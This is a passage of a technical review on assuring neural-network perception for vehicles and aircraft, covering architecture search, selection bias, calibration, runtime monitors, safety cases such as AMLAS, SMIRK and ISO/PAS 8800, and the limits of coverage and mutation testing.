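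After longer training, the best network classified 93% of the ordinary images correctly. It withstood a simple one-step attack on 47% of those correctly classified images. Valentim and colleagues chose this attack because a stronger one would probably have defeated all the candidates, leaving no basis for choosing among them. The 47% is therefore weak evidence of robustness. After further training on attacked images, the network classified about 40% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a much stronger set of attacks.

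Some early candidates appeared robust because they gave almost every image the same label. They classified few images correctly, but attacks seldom changed their answers on those few. The researchers had to penalise such networks in the score. A search that rewards a pedestrian detector for few misses could similarly favour one that reports pedestrians everywhere, unless the score also counts false alarms.

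*Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a search for architectures that work in unfamiliar conditions. A generative network learns to make images that the current candidate gets wrong, while the search adjusts the architecture to handle them. As with other synthetic images, the result depends on how realistic the generated images are.

Very little of this research concerns safety-critical detection. All the searches for adversarial robustness in Gambella and colleagues' comparison used image classification. Some searches do cover detectors, including *RF-DETR* (2025), but they mostly optimize for accuracy and speed. Woven by Toyota's *Using Neural Architecture Search to Achieve Panoptic Segmentation in a Mobility Environment* (2022), for example, reports lower latency at comparable quality for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene.

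Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, address the safety problem more directly, although they did not use a search. They narrowed two existing lidar detectors by fixed rules and trained them on clean scans and on copies with simulated rain, snow, noise or missing points. Average precision on corrupted scans rose by an average of 4.03 points, while processing time fell by 14.4%. The training data and the architecture changed together, so the comparison does not show how much the architecture contributed to the gain in precision, though training on corrupted scans seems the more likely cause.

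### Searching for calibrated confidence and easier proofs

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the outputs with a confidence of 0.9, about 90% should be correct. Engineers usually sort the outputs into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|$$

Here n is the number of outputs, and group m contains n_m of them, with accuracy acc_m and average confidence conf_m. If a group of 1,000 outputs has an average confidence of 0.9 and 850 are right, its gap is 0.05.

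Accuracy does not guarantee calibration. *Proximity-Based Evidence Retrieval for Uncertainty-Aware Neural Networks* (2025) found that a vision transformer classifier was more accurate than a convolutional network on every data set but clearly worse calibrated. Searching for a well-calibrated architecture might therefore seem sensible.

Tao and colleagues' results suggest that choosing an architecture for its calibration would achieve little. They measured calibration for 39,234 architectures, each trained on three image datasets. An architecture's calibration rank on CIFAR-10 had little relation to its rank on CIFAR-100, and among the 1,000 most accurate networks, the ranks on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet were negatively correlated. Engineers can also correct confidence after training with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one fitted number. The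 rankings before and after this correction were almost unrelated. It is probably better to choose an architecture for other reasons and calibrate it afterwards on data from its own operational design domain.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it instead of searching for a better architecture. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) proposes training that rewards a network when its neurons stay on, or stay off, for all small changes to an image. Branch and bound then has fewer ReLUs to split into two cases. The experiments used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10.

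### Why the winner looks better than it is

Search creates a verification problem of its own. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true error rate of 5%, and a program scores each of them on 2,000 images. A typical candidate gets 100 images wrong, but chance makes the count higher for some and lower for others. The standard error of each measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{2000}}\approx 0.49\%$$

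If these chance errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of 1,000 results lies on average 3.24 standard errors below the true value. The best-scoring candidate would then appear to have an error rate of 5% − 3.24 × 0.49%, or about 3.4%. A safety argument based on that figure would leave out almost a third of the errors, even though every measurement was done correctly. With 10,000 candidates, the apparent error rate would fall to about 3.1%.

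Real candidates' scores are rarely independent, because the program tests the candidates on the same images and many of them will fail on an image with a half-hidden pedestrian. The sampling error they share moves all the scores together, so only the remaining error affects which candidate wins. If the correlation between scores is ρ, the standard error of that remaining part is the full standard error multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, the winner in the example would appear to have an error rate of about 4.3%.

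Fresh test data removes the bias. If engineers test the winner on 2,000 images that played no part in the search, its expected result is 5%, and the measured result will usually fall between 4% and 6%. They can use these images only once, because if they dislike the result, change the search and test on the same images again, the images become part of the selection. The same bias arises when developers train one architecture with many settings and keep the best network, a common practice that DeepMind (2019) describes.

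In practice, candidates also differ in true quality, so the winner is usually better than average even though its score is too high. *LESS* (2026) shows how much the search result depends on recognising the good candidates. One strategy found stronger architectures than another but returned weaker ones because it picked the wrong candidates at the end. A better way of comparing candidates raised the accuracy of the chosen network by 0.577 percentage points, although the accuracy of the best network found during the search rose by only 0.054 points.

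Liu and colleagues report their gains on the validation part of Waymo's public data set, which contains 202 drives of 20 seconds each. If the search also scored its candidates on those drives, luck could account for some of a 0.3-point gain. Luck is a much bigger problem for rare conditions. The fog results from Herd and colleagues include 22 people, which gives a standard error of about nine percentage points. With so little data, a search for the best detector in fog would mostly select detectors that scored well by chance.

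### Networks whose internal values have a meaning

Another way to design for safety is to restrict what a network can represent. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) develops this idea for a camera on an aircraft. The network has to estimate from an image of the runway how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its nose points to one side. Valentin calls these two quantities "content". "Style" is everything else that changes the image, such as the time of day or the airport.

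In the proposed design, the network reduces the image to a short list of numbers, and a linear formula then calculates the outputs. Each content number should correspond to one content quantity, such as the aircraft's sideways offset, and should not depend on style, such as the time of day. Engineers can check this by trying to predict each true quantity from the numbers. Exactly one content number should help to predict the sideways offset, and none should help to predict the time of day. If a content number does help to predict the time of day, the position estimate may change at dusk even though the aircraft has not moved.

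Having named internal values restores some of what engineers lost when they gave up hand-crafted features. This approach suits a task with two outputs better than a street scene, because nobody has a short list of quantities that describes every pedestrian. The part of the network that calculates the values also remains as opaque as before.

Valentin also wants networks to output uncertainty estimates, and asks engineers to check these separately for different conditions. Suppose a detector always gives a confidence of 0.9 and is right 95% of the time by day and 70% at night. If 80% of its detections occur by day, it is right 90% of the time overall and appears perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is far too high at night.

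### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether an input resembles the training data. The proof about Audi's steering network relied on a simple monitor that checked the ranges of neuron values. Other monitors compare several networks trained in slightly different ways and raise an alarm when the networks' outputs disagree. SMIRK, an emergency braking system built for demonstration, also includes a monitor. When a monitor raises an alarm, the car can slow down or rely on another sensor.

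The choice of network affects how well runtime monitoring works. *Can Dense Connectivity Benefit Outlier Detection?* (2024) cites evidence that equally accurate architectures differ clearly in how well they separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and searches for ones that do this better. It also notes that the measured results fluctuate a lot, which makes the search more likely to select an architecture that scored well by chance.

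Engineers judge a monitor by its detection rate (the share of unfamiliar inputs that it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of ordinary inputs that it flags). Suppose a monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 images, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. At ten images per second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers can raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more unfamiliar images.

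Defining what counts as unfamiliar is also hard. Valentin describes a network that has seen every value of two features but not every combination, such as one trained on foggy days and clear nights but no foggy nights. He proposes deliberately leaving some combinations out of the training data and testing the network on them.

Even a monitor that flags every unfamiliar input would miss many errors, because a perception component can also be wrong on familiar inputs. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 2% of pedestrians, and 30% of those misses occur in unfamiliar images. A monitor that flags 95% of unfamiliar images would reduce the unflagged misses only from 2% to about 1.4%.

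Confident errors are especially hard to catch if the monitor uses the network's own internal values. When a network converts two different images into nearly the same values, which Valentin calls feature collapse, the monitor cannot tell them apart. If the early layers discard the faint outline of a person in front of a dark hedge, the remaining values look like those of an ordinary hedge. The detector then draws no box around the person, not even one with a low confidence score that would raise suspicion. A second network or another type of sensor might still detect the person, unless it fails in the same situation.

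## Combining the evidence in a safety argument

No single method described so far is enough to show that a perception component is safe, so engineers who write safety arguments combine several kinds of evidence.

Even a good test result needs other evidence to support it. Suppose a detector misses 1% of the pedestrians in a test. This figure applies to the road only if the test images resemble the road, the labels are right, the developers did not train on the same images, and the car runs the network that was tested. The score cannot show that these conditions hold, so a safety argument treats each one as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

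### Claims, evidence and assumptions

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as a body of evidence with a clear, defensible argument that a system is safe in a particular operating context. Regulators in nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. The top node is a claim, such as "the detector meets its safety requirements on rural roads by day". They divide this claim into subclaims, and keep dividing until a test report or other document can support each one directly. They also write down the context, such as the camera model, and the assumptions the argument relies on without proof.

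For example, an engineer might claim that a detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. One subclaim would be that the measured miss rate is below 7%, and another that the test images represent the roads where the detector will be used. The engineer might assume that 7% is a safe limit. If that assumption is wrong, the detector could be dangerous even if every test was done correctly.

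### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York developed a six-stage method for building safety arguments about machine-learning components, published as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Each stage provides a template for part of the argument.

| Stage | What engineers do |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out which of the whole system's safety requirements apply to the component |
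| 2. Requirements | Translate these into measurable requirements for the network |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data |
| 4. Learning | Train the network, record the reasons for each decision and run internal tests |
| 5. Verification | Test the network on data that played no part in its development |
| 6. Deployment | Show that the component still meets its requirements inside the whole system |

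The requirements in stage 2 cover performance, such as a maximum miss rate, and robustness, meaning the conditions in which the network has to achieve that performance. In stage 3, engineers require the data to be relevant to the place of use, complete in the conditions it covers, balanced between classes and accurately labelled.

Paterson and colleagues make an exception for the verification data, which should contain a larger share of difficult cases than normal use. This makes the test better at exposing weaknesses, but engineers need to reweight the results, as in importance sampling, to estimate the failure rate on the road.

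Engineers may have to repeat earlier stages. For example, if the network fails in fog during stage 5, they may have to return to stage 2 to change the requirements or to stage 3 to collect more images.

### SMIRK's operating conditions and data

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that Swedish researchers and companies built as a demonstration. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages of AMLAS to it and published the software, the data, and the 34 documents and other items that the method requires.

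SMIRK runs in a commercial driving simulator. When the simulated radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether the detected object resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the object passes this check and a few simple rules, such as one that rejects pedestrians detected above the ground.

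The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

Borg and colleagues recorded each of the eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue in 616 scenarios, varying the figure's speed, distance and direction. They also recorded five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, for which the car should not brake.

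They divided the human figures between the data sets, so the people in the tests did not appear in the training data. They trained the network on two men and a woman, ran the internal tests with another man and woman, and used a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker for the final verification. A random split of the images would have put nearly identical pictures of the same person in both the training and test data.

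### Test results and the effect of the monitor

The verification set contained 208,884 images. The table compares four requirements with the results, first for the detector alone and then with the monitor added.

| Requirement | Limit used in the test | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections as a share of all images, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses as a share of all images, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
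| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements once the monitor is included. But the result of 2.3% fails their written requirement, which is stricter than the limit in the test and allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences.

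The 93% limit comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked in trials that it worked for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from an acceptable accident rate.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images well, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the object is unfamiliar. It rejected all the simple shapes in the verification data but also rejected some people. Misses rose from 4,255 to 7,017, and all 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres of the car.

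Borg and colleagues also report results for eight slices of the data, including running, partly hidden, male, female and child pedestrians. The male slice consists only of the road worker, who accounts for 2,546 (92%) of the additional misses. The monitor raised the miss rate for the road worker from 0.08% to 3.8%, but for the businesswoman only from 0.11% to 0.13%. This is probably because the monitor had learned what people look like from just three figures, none of them dressed for road work.

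The slice of partly hidden pedestrians contains people at the edge of the image. SMIRK missed 22% of them with the monitor and 16% without it. If the 7% limit applied to this slice separately, the component would fail. Most of the missed children, by contrast, were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements do not apply.

The researchers also tested the whole braking system. Six conditions, such as the pedestrian's starting point and the car's speed, gave 2,430 combinations, and 25 scenarios were enough to include every pair of values at least once. SMIRK braked as early as its design allowed in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and braking barely reduced the speed of impact. Both scenarios count as passes because the test only required the car to start braking.

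### What "safe" covers

The SMIRK paper's conclusion is narrower than its title suggests. Borg and colleagues claim that the evidence is sufficient for the machine-learning component within its operational design domain, which exists only in the simulator. They also assume that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct.

"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe" states that SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, must never be used in a real vehicle. The simulated world contains only eight pedestrian figures, a tiny sample compared with the variety of real pedestrians. Even if the three figures in the verification data were a random sample of real pedestrians and the detector had recognised all three perfectly, the 95% upper bound on the share of pedestrians it fails to recognise would be 63%. The thousands of images of each figure do not lower this bound.

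### Three lessons from SMIRK

A simulator provides very few negative examples, meaning objects that are not pedestrians. Recordings of real streets contain bins, signs and animals, but SMIRK's simulated world contains only what developers add. The detector learned to distinguish people from simple shapes only after the developers added images of a cylinder to the training data. Borg and colleagues leave open how to specify negative examples for synthetic data.

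The team also found detector scores hard to interpret. In one image, the detector's box around a pedestrian was much smaller than the correct one. The overlap score was only 0.3, so the test counted a false positive, although braking would have been right. The researchers therefore use the term "ghost braking" for cases where the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. The 96.1% in the table is also easy to misread, because the total includes images without a pedestrian. The detector alone found 99.9% of the pedestrians within 80 metres.

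Choosing the best version of a network also involves a safety decision. YOLOv5 normally ranks versions by a score that gives 10% of the weight to average precision at an overlap of 0.5, and 90% to its average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. This favours versions that draw tight boxes. Borg and colleagues used only the 0.5 threshold because it was easier to explain. They could have added terms for children or other groups, but the team would then have had to agree on how much each kind of error matters.

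### ISO/PAS 8800 and the stop-sign example

Carmakers now have an international document on safety arguments for AI, ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Each project has to construct its own argument because, ISO explains, uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements. The document therefore gives no list of tests that would make a component safe.

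In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through an example for BSI, the British standards body, in which a car has to recognise stop signs with a camera and a YOLO detector. The example closely follows the stages of AMLAS, which Hawkins helped to develop.

Engineers start with the number of missed stop signs they can accept per 1,000 miles and work out how well the detector must perform. Hawkins derives a requirement that the detector find the stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Later software combines the results from many frames, so missing a sign in one frame does little harm.

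A detector can meet this requirement and still miss far too many stop signs. Suppose the car may miss one sign in 10,000, and the detector recognises 19 out of 20 signs in every frame where they appear but never recognises the twentieth. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, the detector is right in 95% of them. It meets the requirement but misses 500 times as many signs as allowed. Engineers would need a second requirement that limits how often the detector misses the same sign in many consecutive frames, as SMIRK's requirement for sequences does.

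Hawkins then combines the requirements for misses, false alarms and position into a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Engineers have to show that a component that meets this threshold also meets all three original requirements. That will be difficult, because a good result on one kind of error can compensate for a poor result on another.

**Data.** ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to analyse how gaps in their data could cause safety problems, and to trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. In the example, the developers use about 52,000 images from German roads for a car in Britain, so they remove signs that Britain does not use. They also require images of every possible combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The values they list give 1,728 combinations. Not all of these can occur, but if the images were spread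 evenly across them, each combination would have about 30 images, which is fewer than one for each of the 43 types of sign. Images with heavy rain are scarce, so the developers add synthetic ones.

The developers also require equal numbers of every type of sign, but have too few images of some wildlife warnings. They merge these signs into one class, which balances the data set but leaves the detector unable to tell them apart.

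**Architecture.** Developers have to justify their choice of technology and include measures that reduce the risk from remaining errors. In Hawkins's example, the system can reject images that are too dark or noisy before they reach the detector, and the car can then switch to a safe state. Developers also have to check whether differences between the training computers and the car's hardware could affect safety.

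ISO/PAS 8800 requires separate tests of the component and the integrated system, each with pass and fail criteria. Developers then have to confirm that the system meets its safety requirements inside the vehicle. In the example, a separate team creates the verification data and includes difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The chosen network stays above the 0.90 threshold until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. To use this result, engineers still have to establish how much real fog a value of 0.5 represents.

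ISO/PAS 8800 also covers work after deployment, including collecting data from vehicles in use, evaluating new risks, and retraining and reapproving the network. Developers have to re-evaluate the safety argument periodically, since new vehicles or road signs can make an old assumption false. Hawkins's example ends before this phase.

### Aviation and EU rules

Aviation bodies are developing comparable rules. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked jointly on ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for aircraft products that contain machine learning. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07. EASA's earlier guidance introduced the term "learning assurance" for justifying the data, the training process and the network's performance on new inputs.

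The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk AI, which includes safety components of many regulated products. Developers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. Much of a safety case could serve as evidence that they have done so. For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves most of these duties to EU laws on vehicle approval and aviation, and requires future rules under those laws to take its requirements into account. As adopted in 2024, it applied the duties directly to medical devices that need an outside assessment.

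### Complete arguments with weak evidence

Critics object that a safety argument can have all its required parts and still be weak. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had missed serious fire hazards, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

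SMIRK's safety case contains every item on the AMLAS list, but its test used a looser limit than the written requirement. A checklist would not reveal the mismatch, because both documents exist and the reported result is "satisfied".

One remedy is for engineers to write down, for each claim, why it might be false and what evidence would settle the question. Paterson and colleagues suggest a separate argument for why the context information is good enough, though they leave it out of their templates to keep the templates readable. For SMIRK, an obvious doubt is whether the monitor will reject people in unfamiliar clothes. Writing this down would have given engineers a reason to examine the road worker's results.

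Others propose putting numbers on confidence. If the top claim needs all k subclaims to be true, and an assessor gives subclaim i a probability of pᵢ, then

$$P(\text{all true})\ \ge\ 1-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

If a safety argument needs ten subclaims to be true and an assessor gives each a probability of 95%, the probability that all ten are true could be as low as 50%. If the subclaims are independent, it is about 60%. To guarantee 95% overall without assuming independence, the assessor would need an average of 99.5% per subclaim. The calculation shows how quickly small doubts add up in a long argument. But the probabilities are personal judgements, and an assessor who overlooks a problem will set them too high.

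Independent review can catch some of these problems. Borg and colleagues formally inspected the requirements and the data specification, with each reviewer looking for faults alone before the group met. They used the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how much work remained. If one reviewer finds 20 faults and another 15, with 10 in common, a simple estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. This works only if the reviewers search independently and all faults are equally easy to find.

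A company other than the network's developer led the verification, but all the inspectors came from organisations in the project. Outsiders can check the work only because Borg and colleagues published it, which was difficult to arrange. The companies were so worried about liability that the project removed most of the information about who had contributed what, so an outside reviewer may not be able to find out who made a particular decision.

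## Do coverage and simulation results predict failures on real images?

Many of the scores in a safety argument are substitutes for the component's failure rate on real images, which is what engineers want to know. Engineers may report that their tests activated 95% of a network's neurons or included 95% of the listed combinations of conditions, or that a detector missed only 1% of the pedestrians in a simulator. These scores are cheaper to get than thousands of labelled recordings of rare scenes, but they are useful only if better scores go with fewer real failures. Researchers disagree about whether they do.

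### Neuron coverage in a toy network

In 2017, the developers of DeepXplore, a tool for testing networks, proposed neuron coverage as a counterpart to the structural coverage of ordinary code. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test:

$$\text{neuron coverage}=\frac{\text{neurons whose output exceeds } t \text{ in at least one test}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

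Consider a toy network that receives the brightnesses a and b of two pixels, each between 0 and 1. It has three neurons and reports a pedestrian if the score is positive:

$$h_1=\max(0,a-b),\quad h_2=\max(0,b-a),\quad h_3=\max(0,a+b-1),\quad \text{score}=h_1+h_2-h_3$$

Suppose a pedestrian is really there whenever the two brightnesses differ by at least 0.2.

| Pixels (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Score | Network's answer | Right answer |
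|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| 0.2, 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| 1.0, 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.4 | No pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.6 | No pedestrian | No pedestrian |

With a threshold of 0, the input (0.9, 0.2) activates two of the three neurons, so coverage is 67%. Adding (0.2, 0.9) raises it to 100%. The network passes both tests but misses the pedestrian in the bright scene (1.0, 0.7). A tester guided only by neuron coverage would have no reason to try that scene, because the first two inputs already cover every neuron.

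### Finer criteria

K-multisection coverage divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. If each range in the toy network runs from 0 to 0.8 and k is 4, there are 12 sections. The two passing tests reach 5 of them, or 42%. Adding the missed pedestrian raises coverage to 58%, so this criterion does respond to the failure. But adding (0.9, 0.8) instead, which the network gets right, also raises coverage, from 42% to 50%.

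Boundary coverage counts how often tests push neurons outside their training range. Strong activation coverage counts only outputs above the range. In the toy network, a white image (1, 1) gives h₃ a value of 1.0, which covers one neuron out of three. Surprise coverage measures how unusual the combination of outputs from a whole layer is compared with the training data. It divides the scale of surprise into sections and counts those that the tests reach.

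Another family of criteria comes from aviation, where software guidance uses modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical programs. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program brakes if the camera or the radar reports an obstacle and the car is moving. Four tests are enough:

| Camera | Radar | Moving | Brake |
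|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |

Each test differs from the next in only one condition, and the outcome changes every time.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapted this idea to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. For each pair, sign-sign coverage requires two inputs between which the earlier neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the later neuron also switches. This is much harder to achieve than neuron coverage. Two neighbouring layers with 100 neurons each have 10,000 such pairs between them.

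### How few inputs neuron coverage needs

Sun and colleagues also showed that plain neuron coverage is easy to reach. They trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, each with an accuracy of at least 97%. For each network, they picked 25 test images at random, which covered almost 100% of the neurons but revealed no adversarial examples.

Other papers often cite this as a result about 25 random inputs, which is slightly inaccurate because Sun and colleagues gave the black pixels small random brightness values to raise coverage. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, found that ten random inputs covered on average only 30.5% of the neurons in three other digit networks. But in one of the three, two specially generated inputs covered all the neurons, and many more failures were found after coverage had reached 100%.

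The threshold explains part of this variation. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports neuron coverage for complete test sets at four thresholds. The networks tested include TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centre line and its heading from an 8-by-16-pixel image of the runway.

| Network | Test images | Threshold 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
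|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (digits) | 10,000 | 100% | 61.9% | 31.0% | 23.8% |
| ResNet20 (photographs) | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 14.0% |
| TinyTaxiNet (runways) | 7,386 | 67.7% | 67.7% | 61.8% | 52.9% |

An engineer could report 100% or 14% coverage for the same photographs and the same network. The runway result is also hard to interpret. About a third of the neurons stayed inactive for all 7,386 images, either because the tests lack some kind of scene or because no realistic image would activate those neurons, in which case full coverage is the wrong target.

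### Whether coverage tracks the errors that tests find

Larger test sets usually have higher coverage, so a fair comparison needs sets of equal size. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*. They started with 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, which gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%. The increase from adversarial images is therefore not, on its own, evidence that coverage detects faults.

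In their main study, Chen and colleagues kept the test set size fixed and compared seven coverage measures on nine combinations of network and data, involving digits, photographs, speech and steering. For each combination and each way of altering the inputs, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, mixing ordinary and altered inputs in random proportions. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between coverage and the share of altered inputs. This correlation is 1 if the two always rise together, 0 if their rankings are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

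The table gives some of the results. In its last two rows, the test sets contain only ordinary images, and the correlation is with the share of images the network got wrong.

| Network and test sets | Neuron coverage | K-multisection | Strong activation | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (LeNet-5), adversarial | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (ResNet-20), adversarial | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
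| ImageNet photographs (VGG-19), adversarial | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Steering network (Dave), partly blocked view | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Steering network (Dave), changed light | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG-19), ordinary | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| Steering network (Dave), ordinary | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The adversarial rows all use Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The changed-light row is the most worrying for road tests because sets with more altered-light images had lower neuron coverage. An engineer who chose the set with the highest coverage would have picked one with few lighting changes.

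On ordinary images, 45 of the 61 correlations were not statistically significant, 13 were weakly positive and 3 were negative. None reached 0.4, the level at which Chen and colleagues call a correlation moderate. They also tried sign-sign coverage on one CIFAR-10 network, where its correlation with the share of adversarial images was −0.54.

Surprise coverage did best, with at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine combinations. But it depends heavily on the upper limit on surprise that engineers choose, above which it ignores inputs as irrelevant. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation fell from 0.91 to −0.21 for digits and from 0.68 to −0.86 for photographs. They found no guidance on how to choose the limit.

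The results on ordinary images are weaker evidence against coverage than they seem. Chen and colleagues drew all the sets for a network at random from the same collection, so the sets contained similar shares of errors. VGG-19 got about 35% of its images wrong. For random sets of 1,000, the standard deviation of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.353\times 0.647}{1000}}\approx 1.5\%$$

Most sets therefore had error rates between 32% and 38%. A measure might show almost no correlation with error rate over such a narrow range, even if it could be used to distinguish a set with 10% errors from one with 40%.

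*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Li and others in which existing coverage criteria did not distinguish well between equal-sized sets of natural images with different error levels. Doubts about coverage also predate its use in testing neural networks. Chen and colleagues mention a study of Java programs in which coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the ability to find faults once the researchers held the number of tests constant.

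### The defence of finer criteria

Supporters of coverage accept much of the criticism of plain neuron coverage but argue that finer criteria still help engineers choose tests. Usman and colleagues started with 1,000 clean digit images and replaced up to 10% with adversarial ones. K-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage all rose, while plain neuron coverage stayed about the same at three of the four thresholds.

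Usman and colleagues also tested a network with a backdoor. An attacker had added a white square to some training images, so that the network classified any digit with the square as a 7. As they added images with the square to the test set, coverage rose under the same three finer criteria. No version of neuron coverage or the MC/DC criteria distinguished the test sets.

The adversarial part of this defence depends on which attack is used. Usman and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image in a single step without trying to keep the change small. Chen and colleagues explain that the resulting images are often far from ordinary ones, so they easily push neurons past their usual limits. For the CIFAR-10 network in the table, strong activation coverage correlated at 0.72 with this attack but only 0.14 with the subtler one. Usman and colleagues also scaled each measure's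 rise by its own largest change, so their summary charts do not show whether a rise was large or small.

Their evidence on variety is more convincing. They made sets of 800 images that contained between one and ten different digits. Eleven of the 14 measures and settings were highest for the set with all ten, whereas accuracy stayed between about 96% and 97.5% and did not reflect the difference. An engineer with a million unlabelled road frames could similarly use a fine criterion to avoid paying people to label thousands of nearly identical ones.

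Xie and colleagues propose a criterion intended to reflect how a network reaches its decisions. Their method works backwards from the output to calculate how much each neuron contributed. The neurons that contributed most in each layer form a path. The method clusters the paths of the training images, then measures how far the tests depart from those clusters. Blocking the neurons on a path changed the network's prediction in 98.9% of cases on average, which is good evidence that the paths matter. They also report that one version of the criterion rises with the number of natural errors in test sets of equal size. They designed the criterion for classifiers, so it would have to be adapted for detectors, which make many predictions per image.

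Sun and colleagues used sign-sign coverage to generate new tests rather than to judge existing ones. For VGG-16, a large image classifier, between 10.5% and 14.6% of the generated tests were adversarial examples. Their method searches for pairs of similar inputs that affect the network differently, which is close to searching for adversarial examples. To show that coverage helped, they would have to compare their method with an equally long search that ignored coverage.

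Even a perfect correlation in these studies would show only that high-coverage test sets contain more inputs on which the network fails. A safety argument needs evidence on whether a network that has passed a high-coverage test set fails less often on the road than one that has passed an ordinary set of the same size, and none of these experiments measured that.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a test set detects faults that engineers deliberately add to copies of a program, called mutants. A test "kills" a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. DeepMutation, a method from 2018, applies this to neural networks. It can corrupt the training data or training program and then retrain, or alter a trained network directly, for example by disabling a neuron.

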